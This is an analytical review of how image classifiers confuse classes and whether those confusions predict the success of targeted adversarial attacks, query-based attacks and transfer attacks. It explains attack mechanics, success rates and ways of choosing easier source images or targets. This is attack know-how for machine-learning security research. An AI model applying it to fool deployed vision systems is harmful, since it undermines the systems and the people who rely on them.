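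When several labels fit an image, trained models can still predict ImageNet's label more often than chance, apparently because they have learned which of the objects its labels tend to name. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model picking one of the valid labels at random would be right on 29.9 percent of "desktop computer" images, because most of them also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Noisy Student, one of the best models at the time, scored 71.1 percent, and even the much older VGG-16 scored 60 percent.

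Figures from Volkov and colleagues suggest the same for EVA-02, a newer model trained on ImageNet's labels. Excluding pictures without any ImageNet object, about 4,150 validation images have a wrong original label. EVA-02 named a correct class on about 1,400 of them. The old labels count those answers as mistakes, so correcting the labels should have raised its accuracy by about 3 points. It rose by only 0.05 points, so EVA-02 must have given the wrong original label on at least 1,370 other images. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that takes images and text, gained 5.1 points from the same change of labels.

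Vasudevan and colleagues also tested the effect of contradictory labels directly. They found exact copies of 797 validation images in the training set, each with a different label there. A ResNet-50 got only 26.9 percent of those validation images right, but 40.2 percent after they removed the copies and retrained it. Most of the improvement comes from how answers were scored, because accuracy rose only from 80.1 to 82.1 percent when all valid labels were accepted.

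When classes overlap, some errors are useless to an attacker. Getting a laptop labelled "notebook" achieves nothing, even if the model often confuses the two classes.

### Shared features and backgrounds

Cats and dogs both have fur and four legs and often lie on sofas, and a network that relies on any of these features will sometimes confuse them. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* found that cat and dog remained the most confused pair even when the pixels were scrambled, which breaks up local shapes and textures. Cruder similarities, such as overall colour, may therefore be enough to cause the confusion.

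Changing the texture of images can make a classifier mislabel many classes at once. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) tested a ResNet-50 on images altered in various ways. When textures were laid over the images, the network labelled a large share of them "elephant", probably because some of the textures were grey, like elephant skin. This is better evidence that texture causes confusion than a high confusion rate alone, because the labels changed when the textures were added.

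The effect of backgrounds is harder to establish. Bennett and Min suspected that some networks label ships "plane" because of the background. They took two such pictures, found the pixels that most influenced the label, and blacked out areas around the influential pixels that lay outside the ship. The network then labelled both pictures "ship". Two pictures can only illustrate the idea, and a wider comparison of scores found no significant difference between errors they attributed to background and errors they attributed to shape.

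Vasudevan and colleagues looked up the training pictures that ViT-3B represented most similarly to each misclassified picture. For one picture wrongly labeled "dishwasher", eight of the ten nearest training pictures showed cluttered dishes with no machine in view, so training could have taught the network to associate dirty dishes with the label. For a hammer standing upright outdoors that was labeled "shovel", all ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors.

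In a larger test, Volkov and colleagues cropped each object to its bounding box, and EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91 percent on whole images to 58 percent on the crops. Many of the crops are small, though, and networks trained on whole photographs handle small objects badly. EVA-02 scored 78 percent on a second set of crops, which kept as much of the surroundings as possible without including another labelled object. The surroundings help, but neither experiment shows which pairs of classes get confused because of them.

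### Distances in the last layer

The last layer computes each logit as z_k = w_k·h + b_k, where h is the list of features, w_k the weights of class k and b_k its constant. The margin between a source class s and a target class t is then

z_s − z_t = (w_s − w_t)·h + (b_s − b_t)

The boundary between the two classes is where this is zero. The quickest way to reduce the margin is to move the features in the direction opposite to w_s − w_t, and a step of length d in that direction reduces it by d·‖w_s − w_t‖. (The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of squares.) Setting the reduction equal to the margin gives the distance to the boundary:

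distance = (z_s − z_t) / ‖w_s − w_t‖

The cat photograph from the first section had a margin of 1.0 against dog and 3.0 against truck. Suppose the weight vectors for cat and dog are 0.5 apart, and those for cat and truck are 3 apart. The dog boundary is then 2 units away and the truck boundary only 1 unit away, even though truck scores lower than dog. A ranking by logits can differ from a ranking by distance.

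That would not make "truck" the likelier mistake. Suppose the distances from cat photographs to the dog boundary follow a bell curve with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. About 16 percent of cats then fall on the wrong side of that boundary. If the distances to the truck boundary have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, only about 0.04 percent do. The confusion rate depends on both how far away the boundary is and how much the class varies in that direction, and the last layer's weights contain only part of that information.

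The formula also assumes that no third class scores higher than the two classes at their boundary. At the boundary between cat and truck, "dog" might have a higher score than either, and the model would then predict "dog".

Two properties of the last layer can make a class absorb errors from many others. One is a high constant b_k, which raises the class's score on every image. The other is a long weight vector w_k, which gives the class a higher score than a rival whose weights point equally well towards the features. Anyone with a model's weights can check for both by setting all the constants to the same value, scaling the weight vectors to the same length and counting the predictions again. If images from many other classes are still misclassified as "dog", the cause must be in the features.

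### Do trained classes end up equally far apart?

Neural collapse, a well-known finding about the last layer, seems to rule out some pairs of classes being more similar than others. If training continues long enough, the features of all training images in a class become nearly identical. In full neural collapse, the class centres also end up equally far apart, and each class's weights point towards its own centre. The centres are 120 degrees apart around their common average with three classes, and just over 90 degrees apart with 1000. "Cat" would then be exactly as far from "dog" as from "truck", ‖w_s − w_t‖ would be the same for every pair, and the last layer would not make any one confusion more likely than another.

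But collapse describes training images, while confusion matrices come from test images. Test photographs of cats needn't land on the cat centre, and they may miss towards "dog" far more often than towards "truck", even if the dog and truck centres are equally far away.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found that features still reflect similarity even among the training images. They merged CIFAR-10's ten classes in pairs and trained a network on the five combined labels until the features appeared to have collapsed. Although the labels didn't require the network to distinguish the two classes in each pair, the small differences that remained in the features were enough for a clustering program to recover the original ten classes.

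This doesn't settle the matter for cats and dogs with separate labels, since training then pushes the two classes apart, which it didn't do within the merged pairs. Beyer and colleagues provide more direct evidence for separately labelled classes. They checked whether the second and third choices of ImageNet models were also valid labels for the picture, and found that this happened far more often than expected by chance, although training had rewarded only one label per image. If a model treated all wrong classes alike, its second choice would be arbitrary. The equal spacing is best seen as an ideal for the training set, and it gives no reason to expect errors on new images to be spread evenly across classes.

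### Rare classes

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, explains why a rare class tends to lose images. The probability of class k for image x is proportional to π_k·p(x|k), where π_k is the share of class k in the training set and p(x|k) is how typical the image is of that class. At the boundary between s and t the two products are equal, so

log[ p(x|s) / p(x|t) ] = log( π_t / π_s )

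If t is the more common class, the right-hand side is positive. An image then has to look more typical of the rare class s before "s" becomes the better answer, so the boundary shifts toward s.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives an example in which a small network was trained on four CIFAR-10 classes, with 400 images each of cats, dogs and automobiles but only 90 of trucks. By the formula, an image has to look about 4.4 times (400/90) as typical of trucks as of automobiles before "truck" is the better answer. The test set had 150 images of each class.

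| True class | Predicted truck | Predicted automobile | Predicted dog | Predicted cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 13 | 103 | 13 | 21 |
| Automobile | 2 | 134 | 5 | 9 |
| Dog | 1 | 7 | 95 | 47 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 | 68 | 60 |

The network labelled 103 trucks "automobile" and only 2 automobiles "truck". In Bennett and Min's six networks, which learned from equal numbers of both, cars and trucks were mistaken for each other in both directions. Class frequency in training is therefore a good explanation for the one-way errors here, though the textbook doesn't repeat the experiment with equal classes. Frequency doesn't explain why most of the mislabelled trucks were called automobiles, since cats and dogs were just as common in training but received only 34 of the 137 between them. Most trucks went to the class they look like. The network was also right on barely half of the test images, so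 the size of the effect may be different in better models.

Class frequency can't explain much of the confusion on ImageNet, because the classes are nearly equal in size. Kirichenko and colleagues count 104 classes with fewer training images than the others, and report that 21 percent of these were among the classes that heavy cropping hurt most. That seems disproportionate, since their two lists of worst-hit classes have 50 entries each and so cover at most a tenth of ImageNet's classes. Frequency may matter much more after fine-tuning, when the new data often contain a few common classes and many rare ones.

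### Unfamiliar images

A model might also default to one class for images unlike those it was trained on. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) proposes that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's output often approaches a constant. This constant tends to be close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input.

For an ordinary classifier, the best such prediction is the list of class frequencies in the training set. In the textbook example, this would be 31 percent for each of the three common classes and 7 percent for trucks. A network can produce this prediction if its features shrink towards zero on strange inputs, so that only the constants b_k determine the logits.

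If this is right, a network trained on classes of unequal size should label unfamiliar pictures with one of its common classes. If the classes are the same size, the default output gives each the same probability, and the label depends on tiny differences between nearly tied scores. The same paper cites earlier evidence that classifiers are less confident on unfamiliar inputs. An absorbing class that receives high probabilities would need another explanation.

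Altered pictures provide a rough test of whether a model has a single default class. If it does, every severe alteration should push images into that class. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, the added textures led to "elephant", but a change of perspective led to "clock", perhaps because a tilted picture on a black background looks like a clock on a wall. Caglar and colleagues likewise found that the class receiving the most errors changed with the kind of degradation. These results fit shared features better than a default class. But the pictures may not have been strange enough to test the hypothesis, which concerns inputs increasingly far from the training data.

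### Why errors run one way

Unequal class frequency, differences in the last layer, and a broad class surrounding a narrow one can each make errors run mainly in one direction.

Suppose a single number describes each image. The narrow class has values spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the broad class has values spread evenly from −10 to −1 and from 1 to 10. A classifier that separates the classes at −1 and 1 makes no errors. If a change in lighting then adds 1 to every value, half of the narrow class moves into the broad class's range, but only 1 in 18 images of the broad class moves into the narrow range. The classes share the same boundaries, but the rates differ ninefold because a much larger fraction of the narrow class lies close to them.

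One class can't surround another in the features that reach the last layer. The region where one linear score beats all the others is always convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it, so the region can't have a hole in the middle. If one class surrounds another, it must do so among the images themselves, and the earlier layers must rearrange them so that flat boundaries can separate the classes.

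Overlapping labels can reverse the direction, so that the narrow class absorbs the broad one. Every bathtub is a tub, and ImageNet has a class for each. Suppose both classes have 1,300 training images, and 30 percent of the "tub" images, or 390, show bathtubs. Of all the training images that show bathtubs, 1,300 are then labeled "bathtub" and 390 are labeled "tub". The best answer for such an image is always "bathtub", so 30 percent of the "tub" images are classified as "bathtub" and no "bathtub" images are classified as "tub".

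OpenCLIP doesn't learn from ImageNet's labels, so these counts don't matter for it. When it confused tiger cats and tabbies, it mostly chose "tabby", the broader word in everyday use. Vasudevan and colleagues allow for broader labels when they score a model. They accept "Eskimo dog" for a Siberian husky, because they count all huskies as Eskimo dogs, but they don't automatically accept "Siberian husky" for an Eskimo dog.

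Training can also broaden a class. Random cropping cuts out a piece of each training image, as small as 8 percent of the picture in the usual setting, then enlarges it and keeps the original label. A crop of a car may show only a wheel, and the network still learns to label it "car". Kirichenko and colleagues argue that this is why heavily cropped training leads networks to label pictures of wheels "car". The class "wheel" does not expand to include cars in return.

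Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by changing the cropping for some classes only. With heavy cropping throughout, the 50 classes it harmed most averaged 53.9 percent accuracy. Turning off random cropping for those 50, which an earlier group had tried, reduced their accuracy to 43.0 percent. Kirichenko and colleagues then instead adjusted the cropping for the 50 classes with the largest increase in images wrongly assigned to them, such as "car" in the example. This raised accuracy on the first 50 classes to 56.3 percent and lowered accuracy over all classes by only about 0.1 points.

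This is the strongest evidence here for a cause of one-way absorption, because the other classes partly recovered when the researchers changed how the receiving classes were trained. With milder cropping for every class, the same 50 classes reached 59.1 percent, but overall accuracy fell by about 2 points.

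## Does confusion predict how easily an input can be pushed into a chosen class?

An attacker who has a model's weights can directly estimate how much a given image must change before the model outputs a particular wrong class. A confusion matrix helps such an attacker only if class pairs with high confusion rates also tend to need smaller changes.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes three possible meanings of success for a targeted attack: success from one source class to one target class (one cell of the confusion matrix), the average for one target over all sources, and the average over all source-target pairs.

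### How far away is the boundary?

Write g(x) = z_s(x) − z_t(x) for the margin of image x, where s is the source class and t the target class. The gradient ∇g(x) lists how fast the margin changes with each pixel. For a small change δ to the pixels,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ

For a change of fixed length, the margin falls fastest when δ points in the direction opposite to the gradient, and it then falls by ‖δ‖·‖∇g(x)‖. Setting this fall equal to the margin gives the estimated distance to the boundary:

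distance ≈ (z_s − z_t) / ‖∇(z_s − z_t)‖

This is the last-layer formula from the previous section with pixels in place of features. The denominator, which was the same for every image in the last layer, now varies between images because the earlier layers respond more strongly to changes in some images than in others.

Suppose a picture of a cat has a margin of 4 against dog, with a gradient of length 8, and a margin of 6 against truck, with a gradient of length 20. The dog boundary is then about 4/8 = 0.5 away and the truck boundary about 6/20 = 0.3 away, so the class with the lower score, truck, is again the closer one.

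The order can change again if the attack caps the change to each pixel, as many do, rather than the overall length of δ. The denominator is then the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If the gradient against dog has 100 entries of 0.8, its length is 8 but its sum is 80, so changing each of those pixels by 0.05 removes the margin of 4. If the gradient against truck is concentrated in a single pixel, its sum is 20 and that pixel has to change by 0.3, which makes dog the easier target.

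As in the last layer, a third class can prevent a targeted attack from succeeding. Suppose the logits are 6 for cat, 5 for dog and 0 for truck. An attack aimed at "truck" lowers the cat logit by 3 and raises the truck logit by 3, while the dog logit stays at 5. Cat and truck are now tied at 3, so the model outputs "dog", which is an error but not the one the attack was aiming for.

The distance formula treats the network as if it were linear, so it is reliable only for small changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, therefore takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds the cap. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step.

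### From clean errors to forced errors

If we count an image's distance as negative when the model already assigns it to the target class, then, ignoring third classes, the clean confusion rate is roughly the share of source-class images with a distance below zero. The targeted success rate at a cap of r is roughly the share with a distance below r. The confusion matrix therefore gives the success rate only at r = 0, while the attacker wants to know it at larger values of r.

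If the previous section's two bell curves (average 2 and standard deviation 2 for dog, 1 and 0.3 for truck) described distances in pixels, the attacker would get these success rates:

| Cap on the change | Cats that reach "dog" | Cats that reach "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 16% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 5% |
| 1 | 31% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 95% |

Up to a cap of about 0.8, the target with the higher clean confusion rate also has the higher attack success rate. Above that the order reverses, though with a very large cap both success rates approach 100 percent, so the order hardly matters. Clean confusion should therefore be most useful when the attacker can change very little or the model is hard to attack, provided that the distances for different pairs vary by similar amounts.

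### Ninety pairs of handwritten digits

The first study to compare class pairs came from Papernot and colleagues. They attacked LeNet, a small early network, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 pixels per image. Their attack worked as follows:

1. Compute how each pixel affects the network's ten class scores.
2. Find the two pixels that, if brightened together, would best raise the target's score while lowering the sum of all the others.
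3. Set both to full brightness, and repeat until the network outputs the target class or the attack has changed 14.5 percent of the pixels.

In a first trial with one image of each digit and no limit on the number of changed pixels, the attack reached the target for all 90 pairs of source and target. Papernot and colleagues then limited the number of changed pixels and attacked 30,000 images, targeting each of the nine wrong digits in turn. Of these 270,000 attempts, 97.10 percent succeeded, and the successful ones changed an average of 4.02 percent of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. Volunteers correctly named about 90 percent of the altered digits when the attack had changed less than 14.29 percent of the pixels, compared with 95.3 percent of unaltered digits.

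The clean confusion matrix could hardly have predicted any of this, because the network made only 59 mistakes on the 10,000 test images (99.41 percent accuracy), spread over 90 off-diagonal cells.

Some pairs were still harder than others. Images of 1 and 7 were easy to move out of their class, but 1 and 7 were very hard to reach as targets. The opposite was true of 0 and 8, which were hard to leave and easy to reach. Images of 9 were easy to move, and 9 was also an easy target. Images of 2 were hard to move.

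The attack may explain part of this pattern. It could only brighten pixels, which on MNIST means adding ink. A 1 or a 7 has little ink, so adding some can turn it into other digits, but adding ink can't remove the loop of a 0. Papernot and colleagues also tried an attack that could only darken pixels, which succeeded 64.7 percent of the time. They didn't break those results down by pair, so it's hard to separate the network's weaknesses from the attack's.

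Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during the attacks to see why some pairs needed more changes. The pairs differed mostly in how hard it was to leave the source class. Once the network stopped giving the correct answer, the remaining distance to the target was similar for all pairs. They link this to the network being more confident in some source classes than in others. The target can still affect the first stage, since an attack aimed at 1 brightens different pixels from one aimed at 8. But if leaving the source is the main obstacle, the margins of a whole row may be more informative than any single cell.

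### A measure of hardness and its flaw

Papernot and colleagues combined success and distortion into a single number for each pair, which they called hardness:

H(s,t) = ∫ ε(s,t,τ) dτ

Here τ is the success rate and ε(s,t,τ) is the average distortion, in percent of pixels, at that success rate. In practice they ran the attack with nine different caps, from 0.3 to 38.3 percent of the pixels, and approximated the integral by adding up trapezoids:

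H(s,t) ≈ Σₖ (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ)·(εₖ₊₁ + εₖ)/2

Two invented pairs, with three caps each, show how this can go wrong.

| Average distortion | Success, pair A | Success, pair B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 5% |
| 3% | 60% | 15% |
| 5% | 100% | 25% |

For pair A, the hardness is 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.4. For pair B, it is 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. Pair B looks four times easier, although three-quarters of its attacks fail. Its success rate never gets above 25 percent, so the integral covers a much shorter range.

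Dividing each result by the range it covers doesn't fix the problem, because both pairs then score 3. It is fairer to compare the distortion needed to reach the same success rate. For a 20 percent success rate, pair A needs a distortion of 1 percent and pair B about 4 percent.

The flaw probably had little effect on the original study, where nearly all attacks succeeded and the hardness matrix looked much like the matrix of average distortions. It would matter far more for a network trained to resist attacks, because the success rates for many class pairs would stay well below 100%.

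One approach is to use an attack that always succeeds and measure only the length of the change. Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, did this on MNIST with an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that searches for the shortest change leading to a chosen class. They used one typical image per digit and measured length on a scale where turning one black pixel white counts as 1. The lengths ranged from 1.21 for the nearest pair to 3.84 for the furthest, with an average of 2.28.

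These differences persist across training runs. When Burkard and Lagesse trained the same network 100 times, the nearest and furthest distances each had a standard deviation of only about 0.1. They also changed the design and the training method one setting at a time. In every variant for which they list distances, the furthest pair was about 2.5 to 4.8 times as far apart as the nearest. But they used only one image per digit, so their results don't show how much distances vary within a class.

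Papernot and colleagues also wanted a measure that a defender could compute without running the attack. Their adversarial distance is 1 minus the share of pixel pairs that pass the test in step 2 at the start of the attack. If 30 percent of the pairs would raise the target's score and lower the rest, the distance is 0.7. They found that its averages for class pairs followed the hardness matrix well enough to be useful for prediction. However, the measure counts the helpful pixel pairs but ignores how much each one helps and how large the margin is.

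### Counting queries

An attacker without the weights can still submit altered images and see the scores, so the difficulty of an attack can be measured by the number of queries it needs. Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019), in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, drew a few thin scratches on each image and used a search program to adjust the colours of the scratched pixels. The program tried a batch of variants, kept those that best raised the target's probability and lowered the source's, and generated new variants from them.

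They counted the queries an attack needed for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes on a ResNet-50 with 93.91 percent accuracy. The table below gives their averages for eight pairs that look alike or share a background. The last column estimates how many queries each attack would need if similarity didn't matter. The estimate is the source class's average plus the target class's average, minus the overall average of about 2,760.

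| Source and target | Average queries | Expected from source and target alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to cat | 677 | 1,991 |
| Cat to dog | 1,169 | 1,904 |
| Truck to car | 1,400 | 3,554 |
| Car to truck | 2,462 | 4,545 |
| Bird to plane | 889 | 1,467 |
| Plane to bird | 1,456 | 2,279 |
| Ship to plane | 704 | 1,485 |
| Plane to ship | 3,157 | 4,349 |

All eight attacks took 27 to 66 percent less effort than expected. Bennett and Min found that cats and dogs, and cars and trucks, are also the pairs that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks confuse in both directions. This is decent evidence that the classes a network tends to confuse are easier to reach by attack, although Jere and colleagues don't report the confusion matrix on clean images for the network they attacked.

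The source and target classes also matter a lot. Attacks on car images took 4,370 queries on average, while attacks on deer images took 1,607. As a result, getting the network to label a deer "truck" took fewer queries (2,325) than getting it to label a car "truck" (2,462), even though a car looks much more like a truck. An attacker who can choose the starting image might do better with one from a class that is easy to attack than with one that resembles the target.

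The number of queries also depends on the direction of the attack. Turning a plane into a ship took more than four times as many queries as turning a ship into a plane. Deer were the easiest source but the second-hardest target, while cars were the hardest source and the easiest target. Deer therefore behave like the narrow class in the previous section and cars like the broad one. Birds don't fit this pattern, because they were fairly easy as both a source and a target.

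Jere and colleagues tried to explain the differences in query counts with WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. It rates cars and trucks as very similar, but it puts birds much closer to frogs than to planes, even though the attack needed about half as many queries to move birds to "plane" (889) as to "frog" (1,764). WordNet's similarities are also symmetric, so they can't explain why moving planes to "ship" and moving ships to "plane" take such different numbers of queries. They conclude that similarity probably matters but that a tree of word meanings is too crude to capture it.

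The numbers for individual pairs are rough. The experiment used 500 images for 90 pairs, or five or six per pair. The averages include only successful attacks, which can make a pair with many failures look easier to attack than it is. The scratches could also have colour values outside the range of a normal image file, so many of these attacks would not work on ordinary pictures.

### Where attacks land when any error will do

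Robustness researchers mostly run untargeted attacks, and the adversarial confusion matrix shows which wrong classes the images end up in. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, made such matrices for six datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, STL-10 (photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (house numbers). All the networks were adversarially trained, so many images kept their correct labels under attack.

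All six matrices were roughly symmetric, and most errors fell between similar classes, such as 6 and 8 among the house numbers. In CIFAR-10 and STL-10, attacks mostly made the classifiers mistake animals for other animals and vehicles for other vehicles, and almost no dogs in STL-10 were classified as trucks.

For one row, Tian and colleagues give exact counts with and without an attack. These are the answers of one adversarially trained network for the 1,000 test cats in CIFAR-10:

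| Network's answer | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 |
| Plane | 18 | 34 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 |
| Truck | 14 | 33 |
| Ship | 6 | 14 |
| Car | 4 | 16 |

The wrong classes come in almost the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the 290 cats that the network already got wrong also count in the attacked column. If those cats all kept the same wrong label, the attack added 448 new errors, and their class order still has a rank correlation of about 0.9 with that of the clean errors. For cats on this network, clean confusion is a very good guide to where untargeted attacks lead, although the deer and horse classes gained more misclassified cats than their clean error counts suggest.

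Tian and colleagues also tested whether the attack could have pushed the same images into other wrong classes. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, an attack had made the network classify 200 images of cats as dogs. They removed all dogs from the training set, retrained the network and repeated the attack. This time, 119 of the 200 images kept the correct label, so for about 60 percent of them, "dog" had been the only wrong class the attack could reach. This figure is only approximate because retraining without dogs also changes the rest of the network.

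In another experiment, they gave the MNIST digits coloured backgrounds, with some digits sharing colours. The backgrounds had little effect on ordinary errors, but under attack the network mistook digits for others with the same background. An adversarial confusion matrix can therefore have large values in cells that are small in the clean matrix.

The source class also has a large effect in adversarially trained networks. Across four training methods, 25 to 35 percent of cats were still classified correctly under PGD, compared with 72 to 81 percent of cars. Cars also took the most effort to attack with the scratch attack. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that attacks need more steps for some source classes than for others and that the wrong labels they produce are unevenly spread. *DAFA* (2024) reports that classes closer to the others on average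 tend to be classified less accurately under attack, but finds no such link for the spread within a class.

### Can attacks reach only nearby classes?

An untargeted attack usually pushes an input into the class that is easiest to reach from the source class. If most attacked cat images are classified as dogs, that doesn't show that an attacker couldn't get them classified as trucks. *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Pan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) doesn't clearly distinguish between the classes that untargeted attacks usually reach and the classes that targeted attacks can reach.

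Pan and colleagues measure how far apart the classes are in a network and use the distances to predict which wrong classes an attack will produce. The best of their four measures counts the steps from an image in one class to an image in another, where each step goes to a near neighbour. They also introduce a "forbidden distance" F_d and assume that an attack can turn class s into class t if and only if d(s,t) ≤ F_d. A later lemma states that attacks can reach only neighbouring classes, but they define neighbouring classes as those within the forbidden distance, so the proof only repeats the assumption.

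Their experiments can't confirm the assumption either. They used only FGSM, which takes a single step, and they didn't try to force distant classes. They checked that the average distance travelled under attack stayed below F_d, but that can be true even if some images go beyond F_d. Papernot and colleagues had already reached all 90 targets on MNIST when they put no limit on how many pixels the attack could change.

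The method had mixed results in predicting which classes untargeted FGSM attacks lead to. Pan and colleagues predicted four susceptible classes out of ten and reported accuracies of 99.9 and 94.4 percent on two CIFAR-10 networks, but only 55.3 percent on MNIST. If the errors were spread evenly over ten classes, any four would account for 40 percent of them, so the MNIST result isn't much better than chance. The CIFAR-10 results are much better, but they may partly reflect a few classes that absorb many of the errors, which a simple count of wrong answers would also reveal.

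*Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) tested whether distance between classes limits targeted attacks by trying every target on CIFAR-10. It used two versions of ResNet-18, one trained normally and one adversarially, and aimed PGD attacks at all nine wrong classes, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Attacks between animals and vehicles, in either direction, succeeded less often than attacks within either group. The difference was clearest on the adversarially trained network, probably because PGD with this cap reaches almost any target on a normally trained network, so success rates there can differ little between pairs.

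This fits the two bell curves above. Similarity between classes helps an attacker most when the attack is barely strong enough to succeed. A matrix from an adversarially trained network can therefore exaggerate how much the choice of class pair matters on an ordinary network.

### How robustness tests choose targets

The choice of target class can change how robust a network appears. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reported three cases. For the average case, they chose the target at random from the wrong classes. For the best and worst cases, they attacked every wrong class and kept the result for the one that was easiest or hardest to reach. A weak attack may do well in the best case and fail in the worst, so reporting only one of them can mislead.

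Later tests check for any error. MultiTargeted (Gowal et al., 2019) targets the wrong classes one after another and counts the image as vulnerable if any attempt works. AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020), a widely used set of attacks, limits its targeted attacks to the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leaves out 990 of the 999 on ImageNet.

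Ranking wrong classes by their logits is a reasonable shortcut because high-scoring classes often have nearby boundaries, but it can miss a class with a closer boundary and a larger gradient. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2016) divides each margin by the length of its gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary, then moves towards the nearest one. AutoAttack and DeepFool both rank the wrong classes separately for each image, whereas a confusion matrix gives one ranking for the whole source class, so it is less precise for any particular image.

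The overall results of such tests don't show how easy each pair is. Suppose attacks toward each of nine target classes succeed on 20 percent of the images. If all nine succeed on the same images, 20 percent of the images are vulnerable to at least one attack. If they succeed independently, about 87 percent are. An attacker with one particular target in mind succeeds 20 percent of the time in both cases.

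*Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) selects targets by meaning instead. It uses language models, CLIP and WordNet to find the wrong classes most and least similar to the true one, and runs five kinds of attack on three networks. It also measures how much the meaning of the network's answer changes when an attack misses its target. Selecting by meaning lets a tester choose targets without the network's scores, but the bird and plane example shows that an attack can be easy for reasons other than similar meaning.

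Newer results also suggest that both the target class and its similarity to the source class matter, though these results come from attacks crafted on a surrogate model. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), attacks on five CIFAR-100 networks reached the target "bicycle" in 85.0 to 95.6 percent of cases but "road" in only 14.6 to 26.5 percent. The suggested explanation is that networks recognise some classes by broad features such as colour, which small changes to an image can't easily imitate.

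*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested 12 models that take both images and text, including GPT-5.5. On all 12, the starting images of successful attacks were more similar to the target image, as measured by CLIP, than those of failed attacks. The differences were small, and the researchers sorted the attacks only after seeing which had worked, so they don't claim that choosing a more similar target would raise the success rate.

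## Do adversarial examples land in the same wrong class on another model?

An adversarial example built on a surrogate has transferred if it also fools the attacked model, whichever wrong class that model outputs.

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the surrogate classifies it as "truck". The attacked model may still classify the picture as "cat", or it may choose "truck" or another wrong class such as "dog". Either error counts as a transfer, but only "truck" is the class the attacker chose.

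### Why a chosen class is harder to hit

Write g₁ for the margin of the source class over the target class on the surrogate, and g₂ for the same margin on the attacked model. The attacker can compute only the gradient of g₁, and pushes the image in the direction that lowers g₁ fastest. The effect on g₂ depends on the angle θ between the two gradients. A change of length L lowers g₂ by about L·‖∇g₂‖·cos θ, so the image reaches the boundary on the attacked model when

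L ≈ (g₂ / ‖∇g₂‖) / cos θ

The part in brackets is the distance for an attacker with full access. If that distance is 0.5 and cos θ is 0.2, the change has to be five times as long, or 2.5. This helps explain why transfer experiments often allow larger changes than tests on a single model.

Even if a targeted attack works on the surrogate, a third class can also win on the attacked model, as it can on a single model. Suppose both models give a cat picture logits of 6 for cat, 5 for dog and 0 for truck. On the surrogate, the attack lowers the cat logit by 6 and raises the truck logit by 6, so truck beats dog by 6 to 5. If only a third of the effect carries over, the attacked model's logits become 4 for cat, 5 for dog and 2 for truck. The example transfers, but it is classified as dog, which the attacked model already ranked second on the clean picture.

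Researchers have become much better at targeted transfer. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* compares several methods by how often they make ImageNet models classify images as "hen". When each colour value could change by up to 32 out of 255, a method from 2021 averaged 28.2 percent, one from 2024 averaged 66.9 percent, and the paper's own method averaged 69.7 percent. With a cap of 16, the averages were 5.3, 28.5 and 30.4 percent.

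### Where transferred errors land on ImageNet

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied which wrong classes adversarial examples land in when they transfer to another network. They used five convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They kept the 19,025 validation images that all seven networks classified correctly. With two attacks, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's, they obtained 289,244 examples that fooled a network other than the one used to build them.

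For each example, they checked how the attacked network had ranked the classes on the clean image. The correct class always came first, so the top five contained four wrong classes. Of the examples, 71.1 percent landed in one of those four, and 59.6 percent landed in one of the first two of the four. If the examples were spread evenly over all 999 wrong classes, only 0.4 percent would land in those four.

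The examples came from a companion study, *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021), which drew a target class at random for each image. A random target is rarely one of those four classes, so nearly all of the 71.1 percent must have missed their target class. The same thing happened in the logit example, where the push towards "truck" weakened "cat" and let "dog" win.

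However, the way the researchers saved examples probably favoured nearby classes. At each step of an attack, they tested the image on the other six networks and kept the smallest change that fooled each one. Such an image has only just left its original class, and a larger change might have moved it closer to the chosen target. The cap on changes was also high, at 38 per colour value, almost five times the cap of 8 in the CIFAR-10 test of animals and vehicles.

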